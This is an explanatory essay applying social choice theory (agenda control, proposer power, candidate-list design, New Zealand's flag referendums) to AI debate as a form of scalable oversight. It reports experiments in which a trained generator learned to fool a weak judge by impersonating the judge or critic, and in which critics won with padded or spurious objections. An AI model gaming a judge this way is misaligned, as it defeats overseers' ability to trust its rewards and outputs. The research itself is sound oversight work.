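Letting three debaters name answers at once changes the result. Suppose each judge votes for the best answer named, the answer with the most votes wins, and the debaters who named it share the reward. If each debater names a different answer, fares wins with five votes. In one equilibrium, each debater names fares about 32% of the time, housing 20% and debt 47%, and each answer wins as often as it is named. With two debaters and a majority vote, each answer wins a third of the time, so organisers can help debt by adding a third debater.

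Wu and colleagues argue that training against a single opponent can make a model's behaviour swing back and forth and limit the range of answers it explores. They train a model against several of its earlier versions at once and report better results than two-player methods on tests of instruction-following. Their theoretical guarantee requires all the players to share a source of preferences. A version with different sources also performed well but has no guarantee.

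A game with more players may also have more than one equilibrium. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that its game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same strategy, but notes that there may be others in which players use different strategies. Irving and colleagues say that equilibria are generally harder to compute with more than two players, and that the most impressive self-play results have come from two-player zero-sum games.

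## When one debater proposes an answer and the other criticises it

Recent experiments use a simpler design in which only one debater proposes an answer, the other criticises it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. With only one candidate, nobody can reorder the list or add to it, but the judge must choose between that answer and whatever happens if they reject it.

### Training a model against its own critic

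Researchers at Google DeepMind used this design to train a model on mathematics problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe the following procedure:

1. A generator reads a problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
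3. A weaker model reads both and judges whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and its own training is frozen throughout.
4. The generator's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic gets the rest.

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those in the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the generator for answering correctly.

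| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with a weak judge and training with the correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution included remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. Preventing this decline is more useful than the extra two percentage points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

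The critic can fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not help, because the critic earned a reward only when the judge ruled against the generator. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

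### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts when no model receives further training. The proposer answered a question and argued for its answer, and the critic agreed or disagreed. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table shows how much the score changed when the judge heard the critic as well as the proposer. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.

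| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions for the judge. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and made the judge less careful. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% with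 one.

In the Google DeepMind experiments, letting the generator reply to the critic in further rounds helped only when the researchers had weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict.

### Correct answers and better answers

In both experiments an answer was either correct or incorrect, so a proposer had little power. If the answer to a problem is 42, the judge should reject everything else, whatever the proposer prefers and whatever happens after a rejection. Kenton and colleagues also told some generators to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction because wrong answers lost reward, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before.

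Training would not correct a preference among acceptable answers in the same way. Suppose the city will use its surplus to repay debt (C) unless the panel accepts another proposal. Either housing scheme wins, as when debaters name answers in turn, so the reward does not discourage a generator from always proposing the smaller one (D). The critic's best objection is that all eleven judges would prefer the full scheme (B), but the panel cannot choose it.

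Asking whether an answer is "good enough" does not solve this problem, because the proposer can still choose its favourite among all the answers that pass. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal for supervising AI on tasks such as programming and research advice, raises the same concern. When many solutions are acceptable, a misaligned model could, over time, use its freedom to choose among them to serve its own ends. The paper suggests another zero-sum game, designed so that models do not exploit this freedom in equilibrium.

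### Take it or leave it

Local referendums on public spending give one side the same kind of power. An official proposes a budget, and voters either accept it or get a default, such as last year's budget or no money at all. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed that the worse the default is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get them to accept.

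Suppose the city has decided to build housing and the only question is how many homes. Eleven judges each prefer numbers closer to their own ideal, and the deciding judge is the sixth when they are ordered by ideal. Let 0 be that judge's ideal, with each unit representing 100 homes more or fewer. The default is −3 and the proposer's ideal is 5. The deciding judge will accept anything no further from 0 than the default is, so the proposer asks for 3 and gets it. The judge is no better off than under the default, and the proposer gets the whole benefit of the change.

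| Default | What the deciding judge accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 to 6 | 5 |
| −3 | −3 to 3 | 3 |
| −1 | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 2 |

Whoever sets the default therefore shares the proposer's power, since they can produce any result from 0 to 5 just by choosing the default.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the default. They point out that a rule intended to restrain spending can increase it. Under "zero-base" budgeting, a programme starts from nothing at each review instead of from its existing budget. If voters or legislators badly want the programme to continue, an agency can use the threat of losing it to win approval for a larger budget. In AI debate, a rule that leaves a question unanswered whenever the panel rejects a proposal would have the same weakness, because it would give the proposer the most power on the questions where the panel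 most needs an answer.

If the default is bad enough, voters can approve a proposal even when they would all prefer the same alternative. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, three voters decide whether to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that all three would prefer a cheaper version.

School budgets in Oregon provide evidence from real votes. Before 1987, the default if voters rejected a district's proposal was often little or no local funding. From 1987 to 1990, the default was at least the previous year's spending. According to *The twilight of the setter* by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

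The simple model assumes one proposer, one vote and no uncertainty about voters' preferences. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

### A proposer who can respond to each vote

The proposer may get to make more than one proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who sees the result of each vote before making the next proposal. An accepted proposal becomes the new default, and the default after the final round takes effect. Everyone knows the number of rounds and looks ahead, and the proposer cannot commit to later proposals.

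Their result depends on whether the choice is *manipulable*, meaning that for every answer except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer. If so, the proposer gets its favourite answer from any starting default, given enough rounds, and *k* − 1 rounds are enough for a list of *k* answers. Otherwise, there is at least one default from which the proposer cannot get its favourite.

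The city example is manipulable if the proposer ranks the answers D, C, A, B. A majority prefers D to C, C to A, and A to B, so the proposer can always suggest something that it and a majority both like better than the current default. Suppose the default is the full housing scheme (B) and there are three rounds. The proposer offers A, then C, then D, and the same eight judges vote for each proposal:

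- In the third round, the default is C, and D beats it 8–3.
- In the second round, keeping A would lead the proposer to offer C in the last round, and C would win. Accepting C now leads to D instead. Eight judges prefer D to C, so they accept.
- In the first round, keeping B would leave two more rounds, which would end with C. Accepting A leads to D, so the same eight accept again.

The city ends up with the smaller housing scheme, although all eleven judges preferred the default they started with.

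As an earlier section explained, strategic judges do not end up with a covered answer if the agenda-setter must fix the order in advance. Here B covers D, so a proposer who had to fix the order could get C at best. Judges lose that protection when the proposer can respond to each vote. Sincere judges would accept the same three proposals, so they do no better.

The outcome depends on the proposer's preferences as well as the panel's. A proposer who ranked the answers D, B, C, A could not improve on B, because only A beats B and the proposer likes A less. On the number line, the proposer gains nothing from further proposals after the first, because once the panel has accepted 3, any number closer to the proposer's ideal is worse for the deciding judge.

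The condition is easier to meet when answers differ in more ways. Ali and colleagues prove that it almost always holds when options vary along three or more dimensions and people prefer options closer to their own ideal. The proposer can then get what it wants even if the voters largely agree and its ideal is far from all of theirs. Under a fixed agenda, agreement among voters would keep the result close to the starting default.

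The condition also holds for questions about dividing money. Suppose three neighbourhoods are to share ten million, and the proposer wants the money for its own project. Two votes pass a proposal, and a neighbourhood that would neither gain nor lose from it votes in favour.

| Stage | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 | Neighbourhood 3 | Proposer's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
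| After round 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In each round, the proposer takes money from one neighbourhood while the other two lose nothing. The neighbourhoods would do better to cooperate, but Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are enough even when every voter looks ahead. Requiring a larger majority mostly delays the result. If ten of eleven judges had to agree, eleven rounds would be enough. The argument fails only if the rule gives someone a veto.

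These results are all theorems that assume the proposer knows how the panel will vote. A model trained over many debates could come close to knowing this, because it can learn from its rewards what judges accept. The theorems also assume that every voter looks ahead, and Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when only some do.

### Revising a rejected answer

In AI debate, accepting an answer would usually end the process, but the proposer could revise a rejected answer and submit it again. Ali and colleagues prove that this makes no difference to the result if the voters look ahead.

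With the full housing scheme as the default and three submissions allowed, the proposer can submit the smaller scheme first. If the judges reject it, the proposer will submit debt repayment, and if they reject that too, lower fares. Lower fares would beat the full scheme 8–3, so the second vote is a choice between debt and fares. Debt wins that vote 6–5. The first vote is therefore a choice between the smaller scheme and debt, and the smaller scheme wins 8–3.

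Judges who vote sincerely would avoid this. If they compare each submission only with the default, they reject the smaller scheme 11–0, reject debt 8–3 and accept fares. When acceptance ends the process, the proposer cannot use resubmission to lead sincere judges step by step to an answer they like less than the default. It follows from the theory that sincere voting is safer here than looking ahead, but neither of the 2026 experiments on critics tested this.

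Resubmission can still help a proposer in other ways. If a panel has a 10% chance of mistakenly accepting a bad answer each time, independently, the chance that it has accepted one after five submissions is 41%. Resubmission also helps a proposer who does not know the judges' limits. On the number line, a proposer with one chance might cautiously ask for 2, while a proposer with several could ask for 5, then 4, then 3, and stop when the judge accepts.

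Judges who foresee this might reject early offers and wait for better ones, but waiting won't necessarily protect them. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) shows that some equilibria of repeated bargaining give the proposer a high payoff even when it is unsure of the other side's preferences.

### Letting the critic name a better answer

The most direct remedy is to let the critic propose an alternative. If the generator proposes the smaller housing scheme, the critic can propose the full one and win 11–0. On the number line, the generator would have to propose 0, because the critic could beat any other answer.

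This again gives an advantage to the debater who names an answer second, so the critic could always win in the city example. If the panel rejected any proposal that lost to the critic's alternative, the city would always end up with the default.

Organisers could reduce this problem by letting an alternative block a proposal only if at least nine of the eleven judges prefer the alternative. The full scheme would still block the smaller one, but no alternative could block fares, housing or debt, because none of them loses by more than 8–3. The higher threshold would also weaken protection, because the critic could no longer block the smaller scheme if three judges came to prefer it to the full one.

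Comparing two answers may also make the judge easier to fool. In a preliminary test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked which was better. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. A critic would also need more than 150 words to explain and defend an alternative housing plan, and longer critiques let the critic dominate the judge. The critic could not put forward a rival answer for the judge to choose in either 2026 experiment, so it is unknown whether allowing this would do more good than harm.

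### Stating the default

Organisers could also tell the judges exactly what will happen if they reject the proposal, so that the proposer can't exaggerate how bad rejection would be. If the deciding judge on the number line believes the default is −5 when it is really −3, the proposer can get 5 accepted, which leaves the judge worse off than rejecting it would have.

But knowing the default does not remove the proposer's power. A judge who knows that the default is −3 will still accept 3. Improving the default reduces that power more, as the Oregon budgets suggest, and a default of 0 removes it. To choose that default, however, organisers would have to know the panel's preferred answer before the debate. When the panel's preferences form a cycle, every default loses to some proposal. Stating the default also draws attention to whoever chose it, which helps with accountability but shows interested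 parties whom to pressure.

The judge in the mathematics experiments only had to decide whether the answer was correct, so it had no default to consider. The experiments therefore did not test how well an AI judge would resist a threatening default.

### Limiting resubmission

Limiting the number of proposals can help, but the relationship between the limit and the result is not simple. If the default is B, the panel can keep amending what it has accepted, and the judges look ahead, a proposer who ranks the answers D, C, A, B gets the following results.

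| Number of rounds | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | A (fares) |
| 2 | C (debt) |
| 3 or more, with a known limit | D (smaller housing scheme) |
| No limit | A (fares) |

With no limit on rounds, the judges refuse to replace fares with debt because they expect the proposer to then replace debt with the smaller scheme. Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found more generally that open-ended reconsideration limits a proposer's power, because voters protect one another's benefits to preserve their own bargaining position. Ali and colleagues prove that raising a known limit on rounds never hurts the proposer, and that having no limit is never better for the proposer than having a single round, so a proposer may benefit from inventing a deadline.

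Allowing only one proposal is the simplest safeguard, but the city could lose a good plan over one fixable flaw. It also lets the proposer exploit a bad default. Allowing unlimited proposals would be expensive and would give an error-prone panel more chances to make a mistake. In practice, the debates would still have to stop when the budget for running them ran out.

A compromise would be to end the process at random, with a small chance of stopping after each round. Ali and colleagues note that the theory of unlimited rounds can also cover this case, so the proposer should lose much of the advantage that a known deadline gives it. The end point would have to stay secret, because a proposer who learns it three rounds ahead can take everything when the question is how to divide money. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested any of these limits with AI debaters, and in both the generator submitted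 one answer to each question.

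## When judges or a neutral party write the list of answers

Debaters can influence the verdict if they choose which answers to debate. Organisers could instead have the judges, a committee or a separate AI model write the list, and then assign each answer to a debater. The debaters would control only their arguments, but whoever wrote the list could still decide the verdict by leaving answers out.

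In the city example, the right omissions can make any of the four answers win.

| Answers on the list | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | A (fares) | 8–3 against each |
| B, C, D | B (housing) | 8–3 against C, 11–0 against D |
| A, C | C (debt) | 6–5 |
| C, D | D (smaller housing scheme) | 8–3 |

Each winner beats every other answer on its list head-to-head, so any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner will elect it, whatever the order or bracket. Borda's rule does not always elect a Condorcet winner, but it gives the same four results here.

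### From suggestions to a final list

These results can occur even if nobody openly strikes out an answer. A list is usually written in several stages, and an ordinary administrative decision at any stage can change the verdict.

| Stage | Decision | How it could change the city's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting suggestions | Whom to ask, and in what words | People asked how to "spend" the surplus may not suggest repaying debt. Without C, A wins. |
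| Merging duplicates | Which suggestions count as the same, and which version to keep | If an official merges the two housing schemes and keeps the smaller one, nobody can vote for B. |
| Screening | Which criteria an answer must meet | "No permanent commitments" rules out lower fares, so B wins. "Something residents can use" rules out debt, so A wins. |
| Shortening | How many answers to keep, and how to choose them | If the two answers with the most first choices go through, A takes one place, and B and C tie for the other. A beats B but loses to C. |
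| Freezing | When to stop accepting answers | If the list closes before anyone suggests debt, A wins. |

Screening is probably the hardest stage to police, because a criterion can sound sensible and still favour one answer without naming it, as both criteria in the table do. Organisers can make it harder to tailor criteria to a particular answer by publishing them before inviting suggestions.

Merging is risky for a different reason. The official may keep the smaller scheme, D, only because it came with better cost estimates. All eleven judges prefer the deleted scheme to D, but A, C and D form a cycle, so D would win a third of the time if organisers drew the order at random.

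### New Zealand's flag

New Zealand went through most of these stages in public when it considered changing its flag. The government appointed a panel to choose the designs for the vote. A Cabinet paper, the Office of the Deputy Prime Minister's *New Zealand Flag Referendums (First Flag Referendum) Amendment Order 2015* (2015), records that the panel's original task was to recommend five or six designs. In March 2015, Cabinet settled on four.

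The public suggested 10,292 designs for a New Zealand flag. The Flag Consideration Panel's *Release of Flag Consideration Panel meeting documents 4 November 2015* (2015) lists the panel's criteria, such as that a flag should be unmistakably from New Zealand and should not become dated. The panel took confidential advice from experts on culture, flags, art and design. It worked towards a unanimous decision and did not vote, score or rank the designs, or record their merits and faults. Outsiders who read the criteria therefore could not trace why a particular design had failed.

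Three of the panel's four designs showed a silver fern, and two of those were the same design in different colours. After the list became law on 1 September, about 50,000 people signed an online petition for a geometric design called Red Peak (VOA, 2015). Parliament added it on 24 September, eight weeks before voting began. Voters ranked the five designs, and officials counted the votes by instant runoff. The result is in the New Zealand Gazette (2015).

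| Design | First choices | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Silver fern (red, white and blue) | 580,241 | 655,466 |
| Silver fern (black, white and blue) | 559,587 | 670,790 |
| Red Peak | 122,152 | – |
| Silver fern (black and white) | 78,925 | – |
| Koru | 52,710 | – |

Adding Red Peak almost certainly did not change the winner. Without it, its supporters' votes would have gone to their next choices. Even if all of those votes and all of Koru's had gone to the black and white fern, that design would have had about 254,000 votes, less than half the total of either leading fern. If the same people had voted and ranked the other designs in the same order, the same two ferns would have reached the final count, and the black, white and blue one would have won.

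In March 2016 the winning fern lost to the existing flag by 921,876 votes to 1,208,702, according to the Electoral Commission's *Second Referendum on the New Zealand Flag* (2016).

### Nominations from the judges

The petition let members of the public challenge the panel's list. In AI debate, the judges could nominate every answer on the list. Organisers would have to decide how many answers each judge may nominate and how many nominations an answer needs to be included.

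If each of the eleven judges nominates a favourite and one nomination puts an answer on the list, the list is A, B and C. The smaller housing scheme is left off because nobody nominates it, but a compromise that every judge ranks second would be left off too. Giving each judge two nominations would add such a compromise, but also the smaller scheme, which three judges rank second. If all 22 nominations were different, a round robin would need 231 debates.

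A higher threshold keeps the list short but gives judges a reason to nominate strategically. Suppose each judge may nominate one answer, and an answer needs four nominations. If all the judges nominate their favourites, only fares qualify, with five. The three judges who favour housing like fares least. If they nominate debt instead of housing, debt gets six nominations and then beats fares 6–5. These judges get their third choice instead of their last. Housing would have beaten debt 8–3, but it is not on the list.

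### When anyone can add an answer

Organisers could also let the judges keep adding answers until nobody wants to add another. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2004) model this arrangement in *Equilibrium agenda formation*. Any voter may add any possible answer, and the group votes when the additions stop. Voters judge an addition by the final result they expect after others have responded to it. The list can stop growing only if no voter would prefer the result of extending it.

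Their main result concerns voting rules that ignore the order of the answers and never choose an answer if everybody prefers the same alternative on the list. Under any such rule, the winning answer is the one that would have won if every possible answer had been on the list.

The proof works backwards from the full list. Suppose only one answer is missing, and the current list and the full list would produce different winners. At least one judge must prefer the full list's winner, because otherwise the rule would have chosen an answer from the full list that everyone ranked below another answer on it. That judge adds the missing answer. When two answers are missing, the judges can foresee this, so the same argument applies. It repeats in this way back to the shortest list.

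For example, suppose the judges use ranked pairs and the list contains only fares and debt. Debt would win 6–5, so one of the five judges who prefer fares adds housing, and fares then win. Under Borda's rule, a judge who is free to add answers can also add the smaller housing scheme to help the full one, and the model predicts that somebody will.

The result is stronger when there is a Condorcet winner. Dutta and colleagues prove that this answer wins from any starting list, under any rule that elects the Condorcet winner among the listed answers when there is one. If the answer is missing from the list, a majority prefers it to whatever would win without it, so somebody has a reason to add it. For the amendment procedure with strategic judges, the answers that can win form the Banks set, which is A, B and C in the city example.

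This theorem is the best theoretical case for letting judges write the list, but it assumes that judges can nominate answers without effort or penalty, and that they know both the possible answers and one another's preferences. Judges can't add an answer that none of them has thought of. The theorem also requires that anyone can propose any answer. If a debater is the only one who can enter its answer, it may gain by not entering it, as explained in the section on Borda's rule.

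Organisers might require several judges to support each addition. This should not exclude a Condorcet winner, since at least six of the eleven judges gain from adding one. In a cycle, fewer may gain. For example, only five gain when housing is added to a list of fares and debt, so a rule requiring six supporters would leave debt as the winner. In a three-voter example with sincere voting, Dutta and colleagues find that one voter wants to make a proposal that no other voter would second.

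### Statements written by an AI mediator

A neutral drafter could suggest answers that the judges would not have thought of. The best-tested AI drafter is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built to help people find common ground and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people in the following way:

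1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. One language model drafts statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. The group ranks the drafts that survive, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each person criticises the winner, and the machine uses the criticisms to draft new statements for another vote.

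The voting rule is the Schulze method, which, like ranked pairs, meets Tideman's condition on near-duplicates. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Participants in three further groups preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time.

Participants control the opinions, the criticisms and the final ranking, but they see few of the drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine samples 16 drafts, keeps the predicted winner, and does this four times, so participants rank only four of 64 drafts. Whoever trains the two models has far more influence over the list than any participant.

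*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) acknowledges that the system had no special mechanism for producing a diverse or representative set of drafts. It only prevented exact repeats. If all 16 drafts are variations on one idea, the voting rule can only choose among those variations.

Aiming for broad agreement also restricts the list. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's objection that seeking consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. Answers that everyone accepts can also be too vague to use. All eleven judges might endorse a promise to "invest responsibly in the city's future", but the city would still not know what to do with its surplus.

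### Lists that represent minorities

Another approach is to write a list that covers the range of opinion. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) have a language model write a statement that a large group would strongly support, set that group aside, and write the next statement for the people who remain. For a list of *k* statements, they give a guarantee to any group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the participants. If some statement would satisfy everyone in the group to a certain degree, at least one member will be matched to a statement on the list that satisfies them at least as much. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones nobody has suggested, but it assumes that the model writes the best statement for each group and predicts people's views perfectly.

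They used the process to turn 100 Americans' opinions on abortion into five statements. In a new sample of 100, 84 people said that the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is good evidence that a model can summarise a range of views, but a list can represent most people well and still omit an answer that would change the verdict. With eleven judges and a list of three, only groups of four or more are guaranteed an answer on the list. The three judges who favour repaying debt have no such guarantee, and fares win if debt is left off. A list of four would guarantee debt a place.

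Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, drop the assumption of a perfect model and prove a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limit the total length of the list instead of the number of statements, and give each opinion space in proportion to its support. Proportional space makes sense for a report on public opinion, but in a debate an answer needs a place on the list and a fair hearing, however few people support it at the start.

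In both systems, participants control the list only through the opinions they submit. The model writes the statements, and its predictions of people's views determine which ones are kept.

### The drafter's habits as a source of votes

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else, which makes it a poor way to find common ground. They propose giving minorities veto power in proportion to their size. A group can block an answer if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible answers to it. That share and the group's share of the voters must add up to more than 100%.

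In the city example, the result of this test depends on which answers are listed. Three of the eleven judges (27%) rank fares last. On a list of fares, housing and debt, they prefer two of the three answers (67%) to fares. The total is 94%, so they cannot block fares. When the smaller housing scheme is added, they prefer three of the four answers (75%), which brings the total to 102%, so they can block fares. The eight judges who prefer fares to housing can block housing on the three-answer list, where their total is 106%, but not on the four-answer list, where it is 98%. Adding the smaller scheme therefore changes the only surviving answer from fares to housing.

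Chooi and colleagues accept that the number of similar statements matters. If a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, they want the minority to be able to block the insult. A rule that ignores near-duplicates would choose the insult if a slight majority preferred it. But in their method, each kind of statement's share depends on how often the drafter produces it, so a drafter that tends to write housing schemes would give opponents of fares a stronger veto. They say the source of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

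They also ask whether 16 drafts are enough. Their method finds an answer that comes close to meeting the test, but halving the permitted error takes about four times as many drafts, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. In tests on simulated preferences, statements that a language model wrote to find common ground did well. When the model was not properly tuned to the population, its statements did much worse than those their method chose.

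*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes applying fairness rules to each word or part of a word as a model writes a single statement. This avoids voting on finished drafts, but the result depends even more on the drafting procedure.

### Consulting a stronger model

The judges in an AI debate may well not think of the best answer, which is a strong reason to ask a capable model for suggestions. But judges need debate because they know less than the model, and this also makes it hard for them to notice a answer the model has left out. They can only examine the answers on the list, including the weak ones.

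*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* treats checking an AI mediator's work as a problem of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. It suggests AI critics and debate as possible solutions. Rewarding a critic for naming a missing answer that the panel prefers to the current winner would work well if the drafter had left out a Condorcet winner. In a cycle, every answer loses to some other answer, so the critic's success would not show that the drafter had been careless or biased.

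Organisers could also combine suggestions from residents, judges and several models, and require a public reason for each deletion. The combined list would probably contain near-duplicates, which is a reason to use ranked pairs instead of Borda's rule.

Using several models may add less variety than organisers expect. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents write and rank statements on behalf of their users. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another. Opinions were more varied when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, though only 33 came from such interviews. Asking people about the particular question may therefore bring in more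 new answers than asking another model.

### Late additions

A debate over housing might reveal that the city could lease its empty offices as homes, an answer nobody had suggested. If the list of answers is already fixed, the judges cannot choose that answer.

Habermolt never freezes its list. Any agent may add a statement when it thinks an important position is missing, which spreads control of the list among the agents. The platform puts each new statement in the middle of every ranking until the agents review it, and then recalculates the winner by the Schulze method. This placement can decide the result, although Low and colleagues call the middle an unbiased starting position. Suppose the eleven judges have ranked fares, housing and debt, and the smaller housing scheme then enters in second place on every ranking. It beats fares 6–5 and each of the others 8–3, so it wins, although every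 judge would put it below the full housing scheme if asked. If it entered in third place, it would lose to all three.

Organisers can avoid this by asking every judge to compare the new answer with the old ones. In a round robin, adding one answer to a list of ten requires ten more debates.

The timing of additions also matters, because someone who doesn't yet know the votes would find it harder to choose an addition that changes the winner. A reasonable compromise would be to hold all the debates, accept new answers that several judges support, debate those too, and only then vote. The judges could use what they learned from the arguments, but nobody could choose an addition based on the vote count. Debaters might still predict the votes, and judges would have to remember a long series of debates. No experiment on AI debate has tested such a rule.

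### "None of these"

Voters in New Zealand's first flag referendum could say which design they would prefer if the flag changed, but they could not choose the existing flag. Of the papers returned, 149,747 (9.7%) were informal, meaning they showed no clear first choice. In the second referendum, which included the existing flag, only 5,044 were informal. Informal votes include mistakes as well as blank and deliberately spoiled papers, but the difference suggests that many people wanted an option that was missing.

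The existing flag was probably the Condorcet winner. In Curia's *UMR Flag Poll October 2015* (2015), which reports an online survey of 1,000 people, no new design got more than 36% in a direct comparison with the existing flag. StatsChat's *Flag referendum stats* (2015) cautioned that opinion might shift once only one alternative remained. The fern design that won the first referendum did rise from 35% in the poll to 43% in the second referendum, but it still lost to the existing flag.

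New Zealanders might have voted for change if they had been asked whether to replace the flag without a specific design to consider. In an August survey reported in Curia's *UMR flag poll* (2015), 52% would have changed to the design they personally preferred, and 48% would have kept the existing flag. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a majority could vote for change with different designs in mind and end up with one that most people liked less than the old flag. New Zealand avoided this by choosing a design before asking whether to adopt it.

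"None of these" can create the same confusion on a list of candidate answers, so organisers need to say what it means. Suppose the list omits repaying debt, and "none" means saving the surplus for a year. Lower fares still win unless at least six judges would rather save the surplus than cut fares. Six judges prefer repaying debt to cutting fares, but a vote for "none" would not repay debt.

If "none" instead means reopening the list, those six judges can vote for it and then nominate repaying the debt. But with all four answers on the list, fares win again under ranked pairs. The panel would hear three more debates and reach the same verdict, although residents who wanted to repay the debt could no longer say that nobody had considered it.

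## What two fixed answers solve and what they leave to whoever picks the pair

In most debate experiments, the researchers supply two answers instead of a long list, assign one to each debater and ask the judge to choose. This removes several of the problems described so far, but it gives whoever picks the pair complete control of the candidate set.

### What a single comparison removes

A cycle needs at least three answers. If there are only two, and an odd number of judges must each choose one, one answer always has a majority. Miller points out that a single two-sided issue divides voters into one majority and one minority, whereas extra options or issues are likely to produce several different majorities. With only one comparison, there is no order of comparisons to rearrange, although somebody still decides who speaks first. A debater also can't lose on purpose to influence a later round,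 because there isn't one.

With two fixed answers, judges who care about the result have no reason to misreport their preferences. Switching a vote from fares to housing can only help housing, so a judge who prefers fares never gains by switching. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem on misreporting applies only when at least three answers can win.

Judges who want the panel to be right can be an exception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. A judge's vote matters only when it tips the result, which depends on how the other judges voted, and their votes are evidence about which answer is right. Suppose an answer needs all eleven votes to pass. The eleventh judge's vote matters only if the other ten approve, and a judge with doubts might reasonably trust ten equally reliable colleagues. Under a simple majority, a vote matters only when the other ten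 judges split 5–5. If both answers seemed equally likely at the start, that split gives the judge no reason to vote against their own view.

### May's theorem

The best-known argument for deciding between two answers by majority is May's (1952) proof, in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, that majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions. For each condition, Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives a rule that breaks it but meets the other three.

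| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every combination of votes produces exactly one result, which may be a tie | Adopt both answers when the votes are equal |
| Equal treatment of judges | If judges exchange votes, the result stays the same | Count one judge's vote twice |
| Equal treatment of answers | If every judge switches sides, the result switches too | Require two-thirds of the votes for one answer but not for the other |
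| Positive responsiveness | If an answer is tied or winning and a judge moves towards it, it wins | Declare a tie unless the judges are unanimous |

Because the rule treats judges equally, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the votes are equal and the rule chooses fares over housing. If every judge then switches sides, the rule must choose housing, because it treats the answers equally. But the number of votes on each side has not changed, so the rule must still choose fares. This contradiction proves that equal votes must produce a tie. If one judge who had abstained now votes for fares, positive responsiveness makes fares win, and further votes for fares cannot undo this. The same argument applies to housing.

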